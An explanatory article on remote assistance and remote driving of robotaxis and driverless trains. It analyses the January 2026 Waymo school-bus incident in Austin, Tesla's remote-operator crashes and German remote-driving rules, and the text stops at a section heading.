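# Who can command a driverless vehicle or train, and when it should refuse

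## Who can intervene, and by what means

A driverless vehicle is a car, shuttle, truck or train that travels without anyone on board driving it. On the road, the hardware and software of an automated driving system perform the whole driving task, usually within set conditions such as one mapped city or one stretch of motorway. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, runs such cars in cities including San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Driverless metro trains have carried passengers since the early 1980s.

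Driverless vehicles and trains still depend on people outside them. Remote assistants answer questions about confusing streets, railway controllers set routes for trains, police officers wave cars through junctions, and manufacturers change the software. Some of these people can only supply information, while others can steer. The stage at which a person's input enters the driving process largely determines how much the machine can check before it complies.

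### Sense, Plan, Act

Engineers commonly divide the work of an automated driving system into three stages: Sense, Plan and Act. In the Sense stage, a car approaching roadworks uses cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to detect cones, a barrier and a worker. Its software also locates the car on a map, labels the objects and predicts where the moving ones will go. In the Plan stage, the software picks an action, such as waiting or changing lane, draws a collision-free path, then assigns speeds along it. In the Act stage, it turns the path and speeds into steering, throttle and braking. If the cones stand in an odd pattern and the software cannot tell which lane they close, it may find no permitted path.

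A person can help at any of these stages. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) classifies the help by the stage at which the vehicle processes it. If the vehicle uses the input only at Sense or Plan, the person is giving remote assistance, and the automated driving system keeps driving. If the input goes straight to the controllers or actuators at Act, the person is driving remotely.

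The equipment on a person's desk does not determine whether they are driving a vehicle remotely or only assisting it. In one example, a car detects something ahead that may be only a shadow, and an assistant with a steering wheel and pedals "drives" over it. This is still assistance, because the car's software uses the input only to establish that the object is harmless, then plans and steers for itself. A visitor to the control room could not tell this from remote driving, so an inspector would have to look at the software in the vehicle.

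The more established definitions come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), engineering standard J3016, and depend on who performs the driving task. Remote assistance means giving a driverless vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation its system cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. Remote driving means steering, braking, accelerating or changing gear in real time. A remote driver can be nearby, such as someone in the back seat or someone beside the car who holds down a button on the key fob while it parks. BSI (2023), the British standards body, adapted the definition of assistance so that "remote" means out of sight of the vehicle.

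In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Koopman (2026) questions the weight companies put on the distinction between assistance and driving. Koopman grants that Waymo's staff do not fully operate its cars from afar, but argues that a car which calls a person for help is not really in autonomous mode at that moment. This argument has some force when the car cannot proceed until somebody replies. But there is still an engineering difference, because an assistant's mistake, unlike a remote driver's, has to pass through the planning software before the wheels turn.

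### From watching to steering

Remote monitoring means observing a vehicle's camera images, position and technical state. Someone who only monitors sees the car slow down in front of the cones but does not intervene. Shi and colleagues do not treat monitoring as a separate category, because people monitor in order to assist or to drive. Monitoring need not be continuous. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's assistants watch no vehicle continuously, and in February 2026 about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000.

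Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives roadworks as its main example of remote assistance. When the car meets an unusual arrangement of cones, it contacts an agent. The agent can view the exterior cameras live, rewind the recording and look at a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected. The agent then confirms which lane the cones close, and the car continues driving itself.

*Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "remote intervention" for orders that neither advise the vehicle nor drive it: starting automated driving or letting it resume, ordering a safe stop, switching the system off, and sounding the horn. In its scheme, a car that can't find a way past roadworks stops, and an operator connects to it. If the obstruction has gone, the operator lets the car continue on the path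 it has calculated. If not, the operator enters an alternative manoeuvre, by assistance or by remote driving. If that fails, the operator deactivates the system and a colleague goes to fetch the vehicle.

Shi and colleagues count a deactivation of this kind as assistance, although Wolf is an author of both papers. The separate name seems more useful for deciding when to refuse a command, because an order to stop or switch off contains no description of the road that the software could check against its sensor data.

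At roadworks, a remote driver would take over at the cones, steer through the gap by video and hand the car back to its system on the far side. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, argue that this works better there than remote assistance, because an assistant can help only once the vehicle has stopped, and the stop may disturb traffic. Their argument is based on an analysis of use cases, without road trials, and Hans works for Vay, a company that provides remote driving. They also note that remote driving depends heavily on a stable network connection, while assistance needs less bandwidth and tolerates more delay.

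### What the vehicle can check

Some forms of remote assistance direct a vehicle much more strongly than others. When a Waymo car encounters traffic cones, a remote agent may report a lane closure, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a whole path. The software can verify a different amount in each case.

A person can intervene by answering a question from the vehicle, for example by telling it that the left lane is closed. The vehicle then decides how to act on that answer. It plans its own path and can still brake for a worker who steps out. But it has little to check the answer against, because it asked only after its sensors had failed to settle whether the lane was closed. The software can look for contradictions, such as other cars driving in that lane, but it will often miss a wrong answer that is plausible.

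Shi and colleagues warn that an assistant's answer can also weaken the vehicle's collision avoidance. If the assistant reports that an area is free to drive on, the system may ignore an object it had already detected there. The researchers therefore require the assistant to keep watching whenever such input takes the vehicle outside the conditions it was designed for. All seven companies that replied to a Senate inquiry said that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. But the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), cites a federal finding that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave it wrong information.

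With an approval, a person permits a manoeuvre that the vehicle has planned and is waiting to make, such as crossing a solid line to get round a barrier. Because the vehicle planned the path itself, its software has already checked it for collisions and can check again just before moving, in case a truck has pulled into the gap. It cannot easily check the person's judgement that crossing the line is lawful there. May Mobility (2026), an American operator of driverless vehicles, told the inquiry that its staff can only suggest driving choices or approve those the vehicle proposes, and that the system can reject, adjust or delay what they send.

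When a remote human gives an instruction such as "take this path", the person proposes the action. J3016 gives the example of a remote human who provides a new path around an unannounced construction site, which the vehicle then follows automatically. The software can check the path against the obstacles and gap width it detects, and check whether the car can physically make the turn. It can then plan a different line or decline. It is much less able to check what lies beyond the range of its sensors, or whether the road crew left that gap for its own trucks. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, states that its system acts on a suggestion only if and when it can find a safe way to do so. German law requires the vehicle to make a check of this sort. By their own account, the American companies include one as a design choice.

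Under direct control, the remote driver's inputs reach the wheels without passing through a planning stage. J3016 gives the remote driver authority to overrule the automated driving system on steering and speed, so any check on those inputs has to come from elsewhere. Shi and colleagues mention software that blocks steering inputs likely to cause a collision, a speed limit based on the distance to surrounding objects, and a safe stop if the connection fails. Hans and Walter describe "shared control", in which the vehicle tests the remote driver's inputs against aims such as collision avoidance and overrides those that fail. Safeguards like these can prevent an imminent crash, but they might not detect that the remote driver has chosen the wrong side of a line of traffic cones.

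The form of the command also matters when someone is hurt and a court has to decide who pays. Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm without proof of fault, negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care, and product liability is a manufacturer's liability for harm that a defective product causes. One wrong answer about the cones could lead to all three kinds of claim, against the company that runs the car, the assistant who misread the picture and the manufacturer whose software accepted the answer.

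### The minimal risk condition

A vehicle that rejects a command or gets no reply to its request must still end up somewhere safe. J3016 calls this end point the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Driverless robotaxis operate at the standard's Level 4, where the system drives within set conditions and handles its own failures there without relying on a human to step in. Such a system must be able to reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

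How a driverless car responds depends on the fault and the place. It may pull onto the shoulder, return to its depot or simply stop in its lane. Aurora says that if no assistant responds, its truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars may stop even after an agent has given advice, and roadside staff sometimes have to retrieve them by hand. Wolf and colleagues explicitly assume for their scheme that every such stop is safe. However, a car standing in a live lane beside roadworks can meet the J3016 definition of a minimal risk condition, just as one in a parking bay can.

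### Trains

J3016 leaves out vehicles that run only on rails. Railways have their own scale, the grades of automation, which the International Electrotechnical Commission sets out in its standards for urban rail.

- At grade 0 a driver runs the train on sight, much like a tram in a street.
- Grade 1 keeps the driver at the controls but adds a system that supervises the driving and can brake.
- Grade 2, as on London's Victoria line, has the train accelerate and stop automatically between stations, while a driver in the cab starts it and takes over when something goes wrong.
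- At grade 3 nobody sits in the cab, but an attendant travels on board. London's Docklands Light Railway works this way.
- Grade 4 is unattended operation. The Copenhagen metro runs its trains without any staff on board, and the automatic system also handles the doors and the departure.

Most of the checking on the road happens inside the vehicle, while much of it on a railway happens between the control room and the train. Railway safety systems include interlockings, which stop anyone from setting conflicting routes and signals at the same time, and automatic train protection, which brakes a train before it exceeds its permitted speed or distance.

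Engineers may close the track ahead of a train, much as roadworks may block a car. The controller, who directs trains and sets routes, then requests a route over another track. Before the train receives permission to move, the interlocking checks the request and grants it only if the route conflicts with no other. The controller needs no way to steer the train because it follows the rails.

### Passengers, police and manufacturers

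J3016 defines a passenger as someone in the vehicle with no role in operating it. A robotaxi passenger still picks the destination and can speak to support staff. When a ride runs into a problem, Waymo connects the passenger to staff through the car's speakers or the passenger's phone.

A police officer has legal authority over traffic but may have no technical access to the vehicle. If an officer announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign, J3016 treats the announcement as a condition for the system to sense, not as remote driving. The order therefore enters at the Sense stage, as traffic cones do, and works only if the software recognises it. Officers can also work through the company. Waymo has a separate team in the United States that coordinates with emergency responders.

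The manufacturer acts before anyone else, using the software to determine what the vehicle can detect, where it may drive and which commands it will accept from other people.

| Person | What they can command | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | The destination and, on some services, an early stop | App or screen in the vehicle; voice call to support staff |
| Remote assistant | Answers, approvals, lane or path instructions; with some operators also release, safe stop and deactivation | Data link to the vehicle's Sense or Plan stage; separate functions for release and stop |
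| Remote driver | Steering, braking and acceleration in real time | Data link to the Act stage, with video coming back |
| Controller (railway) | Routes; holding a train or letting it go | Control-room workstation, by way of the interlocking and the train control system; radio to staff |
| Police officer | Stop, wait, proceed, go another way | Gestures, voice or loudspeaker, which the vehicle has to recognise; telephone to the operating company |
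| Manufacturer | Driving behaviour, permitted area, rules for accepting other people's commands | Software installed before the trip, including later updates |

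## Waymo in Austin, January 2026: a wrong answer accepted

On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant a question about the bus, received a wrong answer and drove past. Nobody was hurt. The answer went through the car's planning software before the car acted on it, but the software did not catch the mistake.

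### How Waymo's remote assistance works

Waymo described its remote assistance in a letter of 17 February 2026 to Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts who had questioned seven companies about their remote staff. The letter says each request from a car goes to a free agent trained for that type of question, who replies and then returns to a general pool. The exchange takes seconds on average. Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases the software resolves the question before the agent answers. It also says some requests are only a precaution, sent when the car could proceed without help.

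The agents' work ranges from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. About 70 agents are on duty at any time, roughly one for every 43 cars. About half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. Agents in the Philippines need a local driving licence, and Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars drive.

More complex and urgent tasks go to the Event Response Team, senior staff who are all based in the United States. They respond to collisions, talk to police and riders, and arrange towing. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January, an agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator.

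The same team has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of traffic. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training. Tesla, by contrast, lets its staff take direct control of a car at low speed as a last resort.

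Waymo certifies agents separately for each type of request and retrains them every six months. It tracks their correctness and handling time, and withdraws certification immediately after a mistake. In 2025 TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, audited the programme against an industry code of practice and spent several days at one of the centres. These measures should make wrong answers rarer, but they don't change what the car does when it gets one.

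### East Oltorf Street

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended both stop arms, the hinged stop signs that swing out from the driver's side. The street has no central divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop and wait. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road.

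The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report of 3 March, uses video to establish what followed. The Waymo car, a Jaguar I-Pace travelling east, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. After stopping, the Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed in the eastbound lane to the Waymo car's right. An agent in Novi then answered "No". The Waymo car passed the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. In total, six vehicles, including the Waymo car, passed the bus during the stop.

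In *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, Shepardson (2026) reported for Reuters that the passing traffic prompted the car to query the agent. The NTSB does not make that connection, but it is plausible because cars passing a stopped bus are some evidence that the bus is not loading. The same sight could have misled the agent. The investigators have published nothing about the software's reasoning or the agent's.

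They have not yet determined a probable cause. The wording of the question suggests that the software had recognised at least a possible school bus. It is not known whether the software had also detected the flashing lights and the stop arms, or with what confidence. It is also not known what the agent saw on the screen, how long the agent looked, or whether the tool offered a reply such as "unsure".

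The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or was looking at an outdated picture. Both explanations look weak. The office says the Waymo staff without American licences are overseas, and this agent was in Michigan. Waymo says the typical one-way delay from its American centres is 150 milliseconds, although the connection may have been worse that day.

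It is also unclear why a single word was enough to release the car. The software may treat an agent's answer as final. It may instead combine the answer with its own estimate, and even then a fairly confident detection can lose. Suppose the software puts the chance that the signals are active at 90 per cent and assumes that agents answer correctly 99 per cent of the time. After a "No", the estimate becomes

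(0.9 × 0.01) ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.08.

The chance of an active stop signal has dropped from 90 per cent to about 8. These figures are invented, and Waymo has not published how its software weighs answers. They show that a car could detect the stop arms quite well and still drive past them if its designers had set it to give people's answers heavy weight. Even an 8 per cent chance of passing a bus with its signals on would be far too high to justify moving.

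### The recall and the later incidents

Waymo already had trouble with school buses. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that can press manufacturers to recall defective vehicles, had opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus near children who were getting off. NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and considered it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

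NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), in which Waymo notified the regulator of the defect, describes the cause the company had found. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. An August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and set off again before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

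The recall of 10 December 2025 covered 3,067 vehicles, all owned by Waymo. The company had finished installing the corrected software on 17 November, so none of them had to go to a workshop. A car with the new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

That correction dealt with an error in the car's own planning. On 12 January, as far as the NTSB has established, the car stopped as it should and moved only after a person had answered its query. Almost six weeks earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had already told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance at stopped school buses, including the criteria by which the car or an agent decides that the car may proceed. NHTSA also requested all video of remote assistance in any such incident.

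On 14 January a Waymo car was involved in another incident in Austin, with a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reported that the NTSB had added a case from 25 March to its investigation. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations by the time of the recall. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes one in which the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

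In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether an earlier remedy worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy. A query is not a finding that the remedy failed. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026) and has yet to determine what caused the later ones. So nobody outside Waymo and the agencies can tell whether the wrong answer of 12 January was an isolated lapse or one of several.

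### What the companies promised

Waymo wrote to Markey five weeks after the event on East Oltorf Street. The senator had asked each company to describe any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo declined, saying the information was confidential. The NTSB published its account two weeks later.

In the same letter, Waymo told the senator that its system "can also reject RA [remote assistance] suggestions if it deems it appropriate" and is "designed to refuse path suggestions that are unsafe, based on real-time conditions". Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, went further, writing that even if its staff were looking at stale images, the car would not act on "any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

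Other companies gave similar assurances. Nuro said that its system overrides any input that could create a safety risk, and Motional said that its cars will not proceed if they detect a danger such as an object in the planned path. Markey's office counts Tesla among these companies, though Tesla's letter does not state that the car rejects bad advice. The letter describes a "safety envelope" of speed limits, connection checks and system checks around what its staff can do.

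Markey's office cites the Austin case against all of these assurances. Although no Zoox car was involved, the case most weakens broad assurances like Zoox's, because a car that asks for help often lacks a reliable picture of the situation to check the guidance against. The case doesn't contradict Waymo's narrower statement about unsafe paths, since the agent in Michigan never suggested a path, but that statement doesn't promise protection against bad advice in general.

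### Why the check missed it

When an agent suggests a path, the software can compare it with what the sensors detect. Waymo's letter refers to a video in which a car delays taking an agent's route because a cyclist is about to ride into it. The cyclist was visible, and the software could calculate that the two paths would cross.

There was no such conflict on East Oltorf Street. The bus was on the opposite side of the road, with other lanes in between, and the lane ahead of the Waymo car was clear enough for it to drive through without a crash. A check of distances, speeds and other road users' likely movements could well have shown no problem.

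The law required the car to stay stopped because the vehicle opposite was a school bus with its signals on. Once the software accepted the agent's "No", it planned as if that duty no longer applied. A separate check on whether each manoeuvre was lawful would also have failed if it had relied on the same false answer. To catch the error, the software would have had to check the answer before it planned anything.

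Waymo argues in the recall report that its cars' sensors remain fully able to detect pedestrians while a car passes a bus. This lowers the risk, but the law makes drivers wait because a child may step out from a hidden spot too late for a car to stop. In the Santa Monica collision, a nine-year-old girl ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. According to Waymo, the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, but still hit her. She reported minor injuries. The speed limit on East Oltorf Street is 35 mph, about twice the speed at which that car began braking.

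### Waymo's defence and its critics

Waymo defends its record mainly by comparing its cars with human drivers. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, pointed out that none of the school bus incidents had involved a collision. He said he was confident that the cars were safer around school buses than people are, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). In its letter to Markey, the company claims that over 127 million miles its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. In November 2026 it told Reuters that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

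In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Koopman disputes the comparison for school buses. He roughly estimates that Waymo's cars break the school bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. He counts two failed attempts to fix the problem, and notes that a person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence. A reader replied to the article that most drivers commit many traffic offences every day, and that a car that does worse in a few rare situations may still save lives overall.

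Waymo's figure for serious crashes covers all its driving, so it is weak evidence about one rare situation. Koopman's estimate concerns violations, not injuries, and he does not show the calculation. The video from East Oltorf Street gives some support to both sides. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers set a poor standard that morning. But the Waymo car had been the first to stop, and it would have obeyed the law if it had stayed there.

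Every company that Markey wrote to refused to disclose the most relevant figure, which is how often its remote staff intervene. Waymo said that disclosing it would reveal trade secrets and that the figure was not material, because the software resolves most requests by itself. May Mobility objected that the companies' figures are not comparable and could mislead. Motional did disclose what its staff help with. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent.

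One known wrong answer can't be turned into an error rate without the total number of answers. If agents gave 10,000 answers a week, an arbitrary figure, and 99.9 per cent were right, ten would still be wrong every week. Crash statistics would not reveal these mistakes if they ended without a collision, as the one in Austin did. Austin's school buses carry cameras to catch passing drivers. Koopman suggests that the cameras are the main reason so many of the reports come from Austin, while in Atlanta reports depend on somebody happening to see the car.

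Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote assistance and is preparing legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. The NTSB can only make nonbinding recommendations. Koopman expected its final report one to two years after the investigation began in January 2026.

### Changes that would have helped

The most direct remedy would be a rule that a remote agent's answer cannot cancel a stop signal the car has detected. A car that had detected an extended stop arm would then wait until its sensors showed the arm folded away, whatever an agent said. Waiting would have caused little disruption on East Oltorf Street, since all the other traffic was legally required to wait as well. However, the rule would not have helped if the software never recognised the arms. It also needs an exception for false alarms,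 or a car could wait indefinitely beside a parked bus with a broken stop arm.

A second agent could provide that exception. The car would stay where it was if either agent answered "Yes", and could pass only if both answered "No" without seeing each other's replies. If each agent wrongly answered "No" once in a hundred times, and their mistakes were independent, both would do so once in ten thousand. Real mistakes would overlap more, because both agents would be looking at the same camera images and the same cars driving past the bus. The second opinion would add some seconds of delay, which matters less for a car that has already stopped.

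The question could also have been clearer. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Two separate questions would have given the software two answers to compare with its own detections. If the agent said the signals were off while the cameras showed a flashing red light, the car could have sent that image back and asked the agent to look again. Nobody has published a test of any of these changes on school buses, so the case for them comes from the sequence of events the NTSB describes.

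Koopman mentions that Waymo could also have put safety drivers on board, or used the bus positions that some school tracking apps provide to route its cars around the buses. Austin's school district had made a simpler request in 2025, asking Waymo to stop operating around schools during pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars obeyed the law. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask Waymo whether it had stopped. Waymo refused the request, and its car met the bus on East Oltorf Street during the morning pick-up.

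## Tesla and remote driving: the person steers from a distance

Of the seven companies that Senator Markey questioned, only Tesla lets its remote staff drive. The company has run robotaxis in Austin since June 2025. In a letter to Markey dated 26 March 2026, Tesla explains when an operator may steer, brake and accelerate a car from a distance.

### When Tesla's operators may drive

Tesla's operators work in Austin, with a backup team in Palo Alto, California. They connect to a car only after its software or a passenger requests help. They can advise the car, change its path or destination, unlock its doors and restart its systems. They can also "nudge" it a short distance forwards or backwards at low speed.

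Tesla's remote operators take direct control of a car only after trying everything else. Tesla says an operator can take over only at 2 mph or less, and that the car then limits its speed to 10 mph. In another answer, it says direct control starts only from a standstill. The aim is to get a car out of a bad position without waiting for emergency services or a Tesla employee to reach it. Waymo's tool for a similar problem is slower, at 2 mph.

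The operators must have held a US driving licence for at least three years and have a clean driving record. They train in a classroom, behind the wheel and on simulated cases, and a typical shift includes seven and a half hours of active work. In its letter, Tesla describes direct control as rare but gives no figures. It also doesn't answer Markey's question about crashes in which remote assistance played a part, although at least two had already happened.

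### Three crashes

Tesla redacted the narratives in its federal crash reports until May 2026, when it released all 17. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (20 July 2026) counts three crashes during remote driving among the 22 incidents Tesla had reported by then for its automated driving system.

In July 2025 a Tesla robotaxi in Austin stopped at the side of a street and would not move forward. The on-board safety monitor asked for remote help. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove up the kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. The monitor suffered minor injuries but did not go to hospital, according to *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes—and the Humans Involved*.

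In January 2026, another safety monitor in Austin asked for help with navigation. According to NHTSA's *Report 13781-14043*, the operator took over while the car was stationary and drove straight ahead. The car hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, scraping its front left wing and tyre. Tesla reported no injuries. Neither Austin car had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

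The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026. A car had stopped on a dead-end residential road and needed help getting out. While an operator was recovering it, the car went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Tesla reported only property damage, and the car did not need a tow.

In the Houston report, Tesla listed a remote operator as the driver type for the first time. The January report lists the automated driving system as engaged, so anyone counting crashes from these fields alone would probably have attributed the barricade crash to the software.

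Electrek sees a pattern in which the software gets stuck, a person takes over and the person crashes the car. It adds that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, which is true by definition because interventions that go well produce no crash report. Still, remote driving was involved in three of the 22 crashes, a large share for a measure that Tesla calls rare and limits to 10 mph. Remote driving has probably caused far more crashes per mile than the software has, but the comparison is unfair to the operators because they take over only where the software has already failed.

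All three crashes happened below Tesla's speed limit, which may help explain why the damage was light. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so a car at 35 mph hits a fence with about twelve times the energy of the same car at 10 mph.

### From the camera to the brake

A remote driver sees the road after a delay, and the car takes more time to respond to the driver's commands. Suppose someone opens the door of a parked van in front of a remotely driven car. The car's camera captures the door opening, and its computer compresses the picture and sends it over the mobile network. The control station unpacks the picture and displays it. Then the driver notices the door, decides to brake and presses the pedal. The command travels back over the network to the car, where the brakes take another moment to build up pressure.

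The delays on the way out and on the way back add up to the network round trip. If this takes half a second, the distance the car covers in that time is its speed multiplied by 0.5 seconds:

- at 10 mph (4.5 m/s), about 2.2 metres;
- at 35 mph (15.6 m/s), about 7.8 metres.

The operator's reaction time adds to the delay. Assuming a one-second reaction time and firm braking on a dry road (7 m/s²), a driver in the car would need about 6 metres to stop from 10 mph and 33 metres from 35 mph. A remote driver would need about 8 and 41 metres.

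The extra metres matter more than they appear to from these totals. If both cars started at 35 mph, the remotely driven car would still be travelling at about 23 mph at the point where the driver on board would have stopped. At 10 mph, it would not yet have begun to brake at that point, because the network delay adds 2.2 metres and the whole braking distance is only 1.4 metres. A low speed limit therefore makes a collision less severe but does not necessarily prevent it.

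The same delay affects steering. An operator who turns the wheel sees the car respond half a second later, and may have turned too far by then. This could matter beside a kerb or in a narrow gap, although Tesla has not said whether delay contributed to any of the three crashes. A fence and a barricade do not move, so an operator with a clear picture should usually have time to avoid them even with some delay. A poor view or a misjudgement is at least as likely as delay to explain hitting them.

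### The delays the companies reported

Senator Edward J. Markey asked all seven companies for their average and worst-case delays. The table combines their letters with the follow-up answers his office collected. The last three columns are calculated, assuming the same delay in both directions for every company except Motional.

| Company | Reported delay, one way | Round trip | Distance at 10 mph | Distance at 35 mph |
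|---|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms | 0.20–0.28 s | 0.9–1.3 m | 3.1–4.4 m |
| Waymo, American centres | 150 ms | 0.30 s | 1.3 m | 4.7 m |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms | 0.50 s | 2.2 m | 7.8 m |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | 0.38 s | 1.7 m | 5.9 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 0.40 s | 1.8 m | 6.3 m |
| Zoox | worst case 333 ms | – | – | – |
| Aurora | none given | – | – | – |
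| Tesla | none given | – | – | – |

The distances show what these delays would mean if somebody were driving the car remotely. Nobody drives remotely at the companies in the table that gave figures, and their cars can still brake by themselves while waiting for an answer. The delay figures may not be strictly comparable, because a company can measure the network alone or include the time its cameras and screens need.

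Aurora argued that delay should not affect the safety of its trucks, which do not depend on a reply. Tesla cannot make that argument while an operator is driving, yet it did not address delay in its letter. This is the most serious gap in the companies' answers. The Markey office cites research by Neumeier and colleagues (2019) suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no federal limit on delay for remote assistance, and no research establishing one.

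### What the car can still refuse

Tesla's car can refuse to hand over control to a remote operator. According to the company, the automated driving system grants the operator direct access only after the car confirms that the connection is good and its own systems are working properly. Once the operator is driving, the car limits speed and acceleration. A speed limit is the easiest refusal to build because the car only has to measure its own speed, not understand the road.

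Automatic emergency braking is harder, since the car must recognise an obstacle in its path and brake against the driver's wishes. Tesla did not state in its letter whether this function stays active under remote control. In the January crash, the car hit the barricade at about 9 mph, so automatic braking probably had not slowed it much. The function may have been off, missed the barricade or reacted too late. The stump in Houston is weaker evidence, because it was hidden and a working system might well have missed it.

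Tesla also doesn't explain in the letter what the car does if the connection fails during a manoeuvre, after the car has checked the link and begun accepting commands. If it carried on with the last command for two seconds at 10 mph, it would travel 9 metres with nobody in control. Motional and Nuro both told Markey that their cars bring themselves to a safe state when they lose the connection. Tesla's cars may do the same, but the company does not say so.

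The hardest case is an obstacle that the car has misread. Suppose a car mistakes a cloud of steam for a wall and stops. The operator can see that the way is clear and takes control to drive on. If emergency braking relies on the same detection as the automated driving system, it will stop the car again. But if the operator can switch off emergency braking, the car will not brake automatically for a pedestrian hidden behind the steam.

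A narrower permission would avoid the worst of both outcomes. The operator could mark the steam as harmless, and the car would ignore only that object for a few metres at walking pace and still brake for everything else. The suspicious shadow in Shi and colleagues' example is a similar case. The operator could still be wrong about the marked object, but at 2 mph the car covers less than half a metre during the signal's half-second round trip, and an impact would usually be light. Tesla has not explained how its cars deal with this conflict.

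### Germany's remote driving ordinance

Germany has written several of these refusals into law. Its *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025) took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires on 30 November 2030. It covers cars, buses and goods vehicles that a person drives on public roads from outside the vehicle.

The ordinance does not restrict remote driving to particular businesses. In its 2024 draft, *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation*, the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport intended remote driving for uses such as shared cars, taxis, local public transport and freight. It also wanted a remote driver to be able to take over when an autonomous car reaches the edge of its permitted area. The law firm CMS, in *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, sees considerable opportunities,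 particularly for transport and logistics companies.

Any such service needs two permits. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle with its remote driving equipment, and the state authority approves the area in which it may operate. The state authority can temporarily require a safety driver on board, or forbid passengers or freight. The remote driver and the equipment must be in Germany. The ordinance also forbids carrying dangerous goods and limits the speed to 80 km/h (50 mph), five times Tesla's limit.

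#### Who counts as the driver

The remote operator is legally the driver while they control the vehicle or are required to control it. An operator who looks away or leaves the desk when they should be driving is therefore still the driver. The vehicle's liability insurance must cover the operator as well as the keeper, the person or company that runs the vehicle at its own expense. Liability law separately determines who pays for the operator's mistake.

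Remote drivers must be at least 21, be employed by the keeper and have held a European or Swiss licence for the right class of vehicle for three years without interruption. They must meet the health standards for drivers who carry passengers. People with severe hearing loss or more than three penalty points cannot qualify. The compulsory training covers the causes of delay and how to compensate for it, motion sickness at the screen, and taking over and handing back a vehicle.

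The operator takes a breath test for alcohol before each shift. The control station monitors whether the operator is present and attentive during the drive. The vehicle must put itself into the minimal risk condition if the operator's seat is empty or the operator ignores a warning to pay attention. An operator may drive only one vehicle at a time.

#### How the rules treat delay

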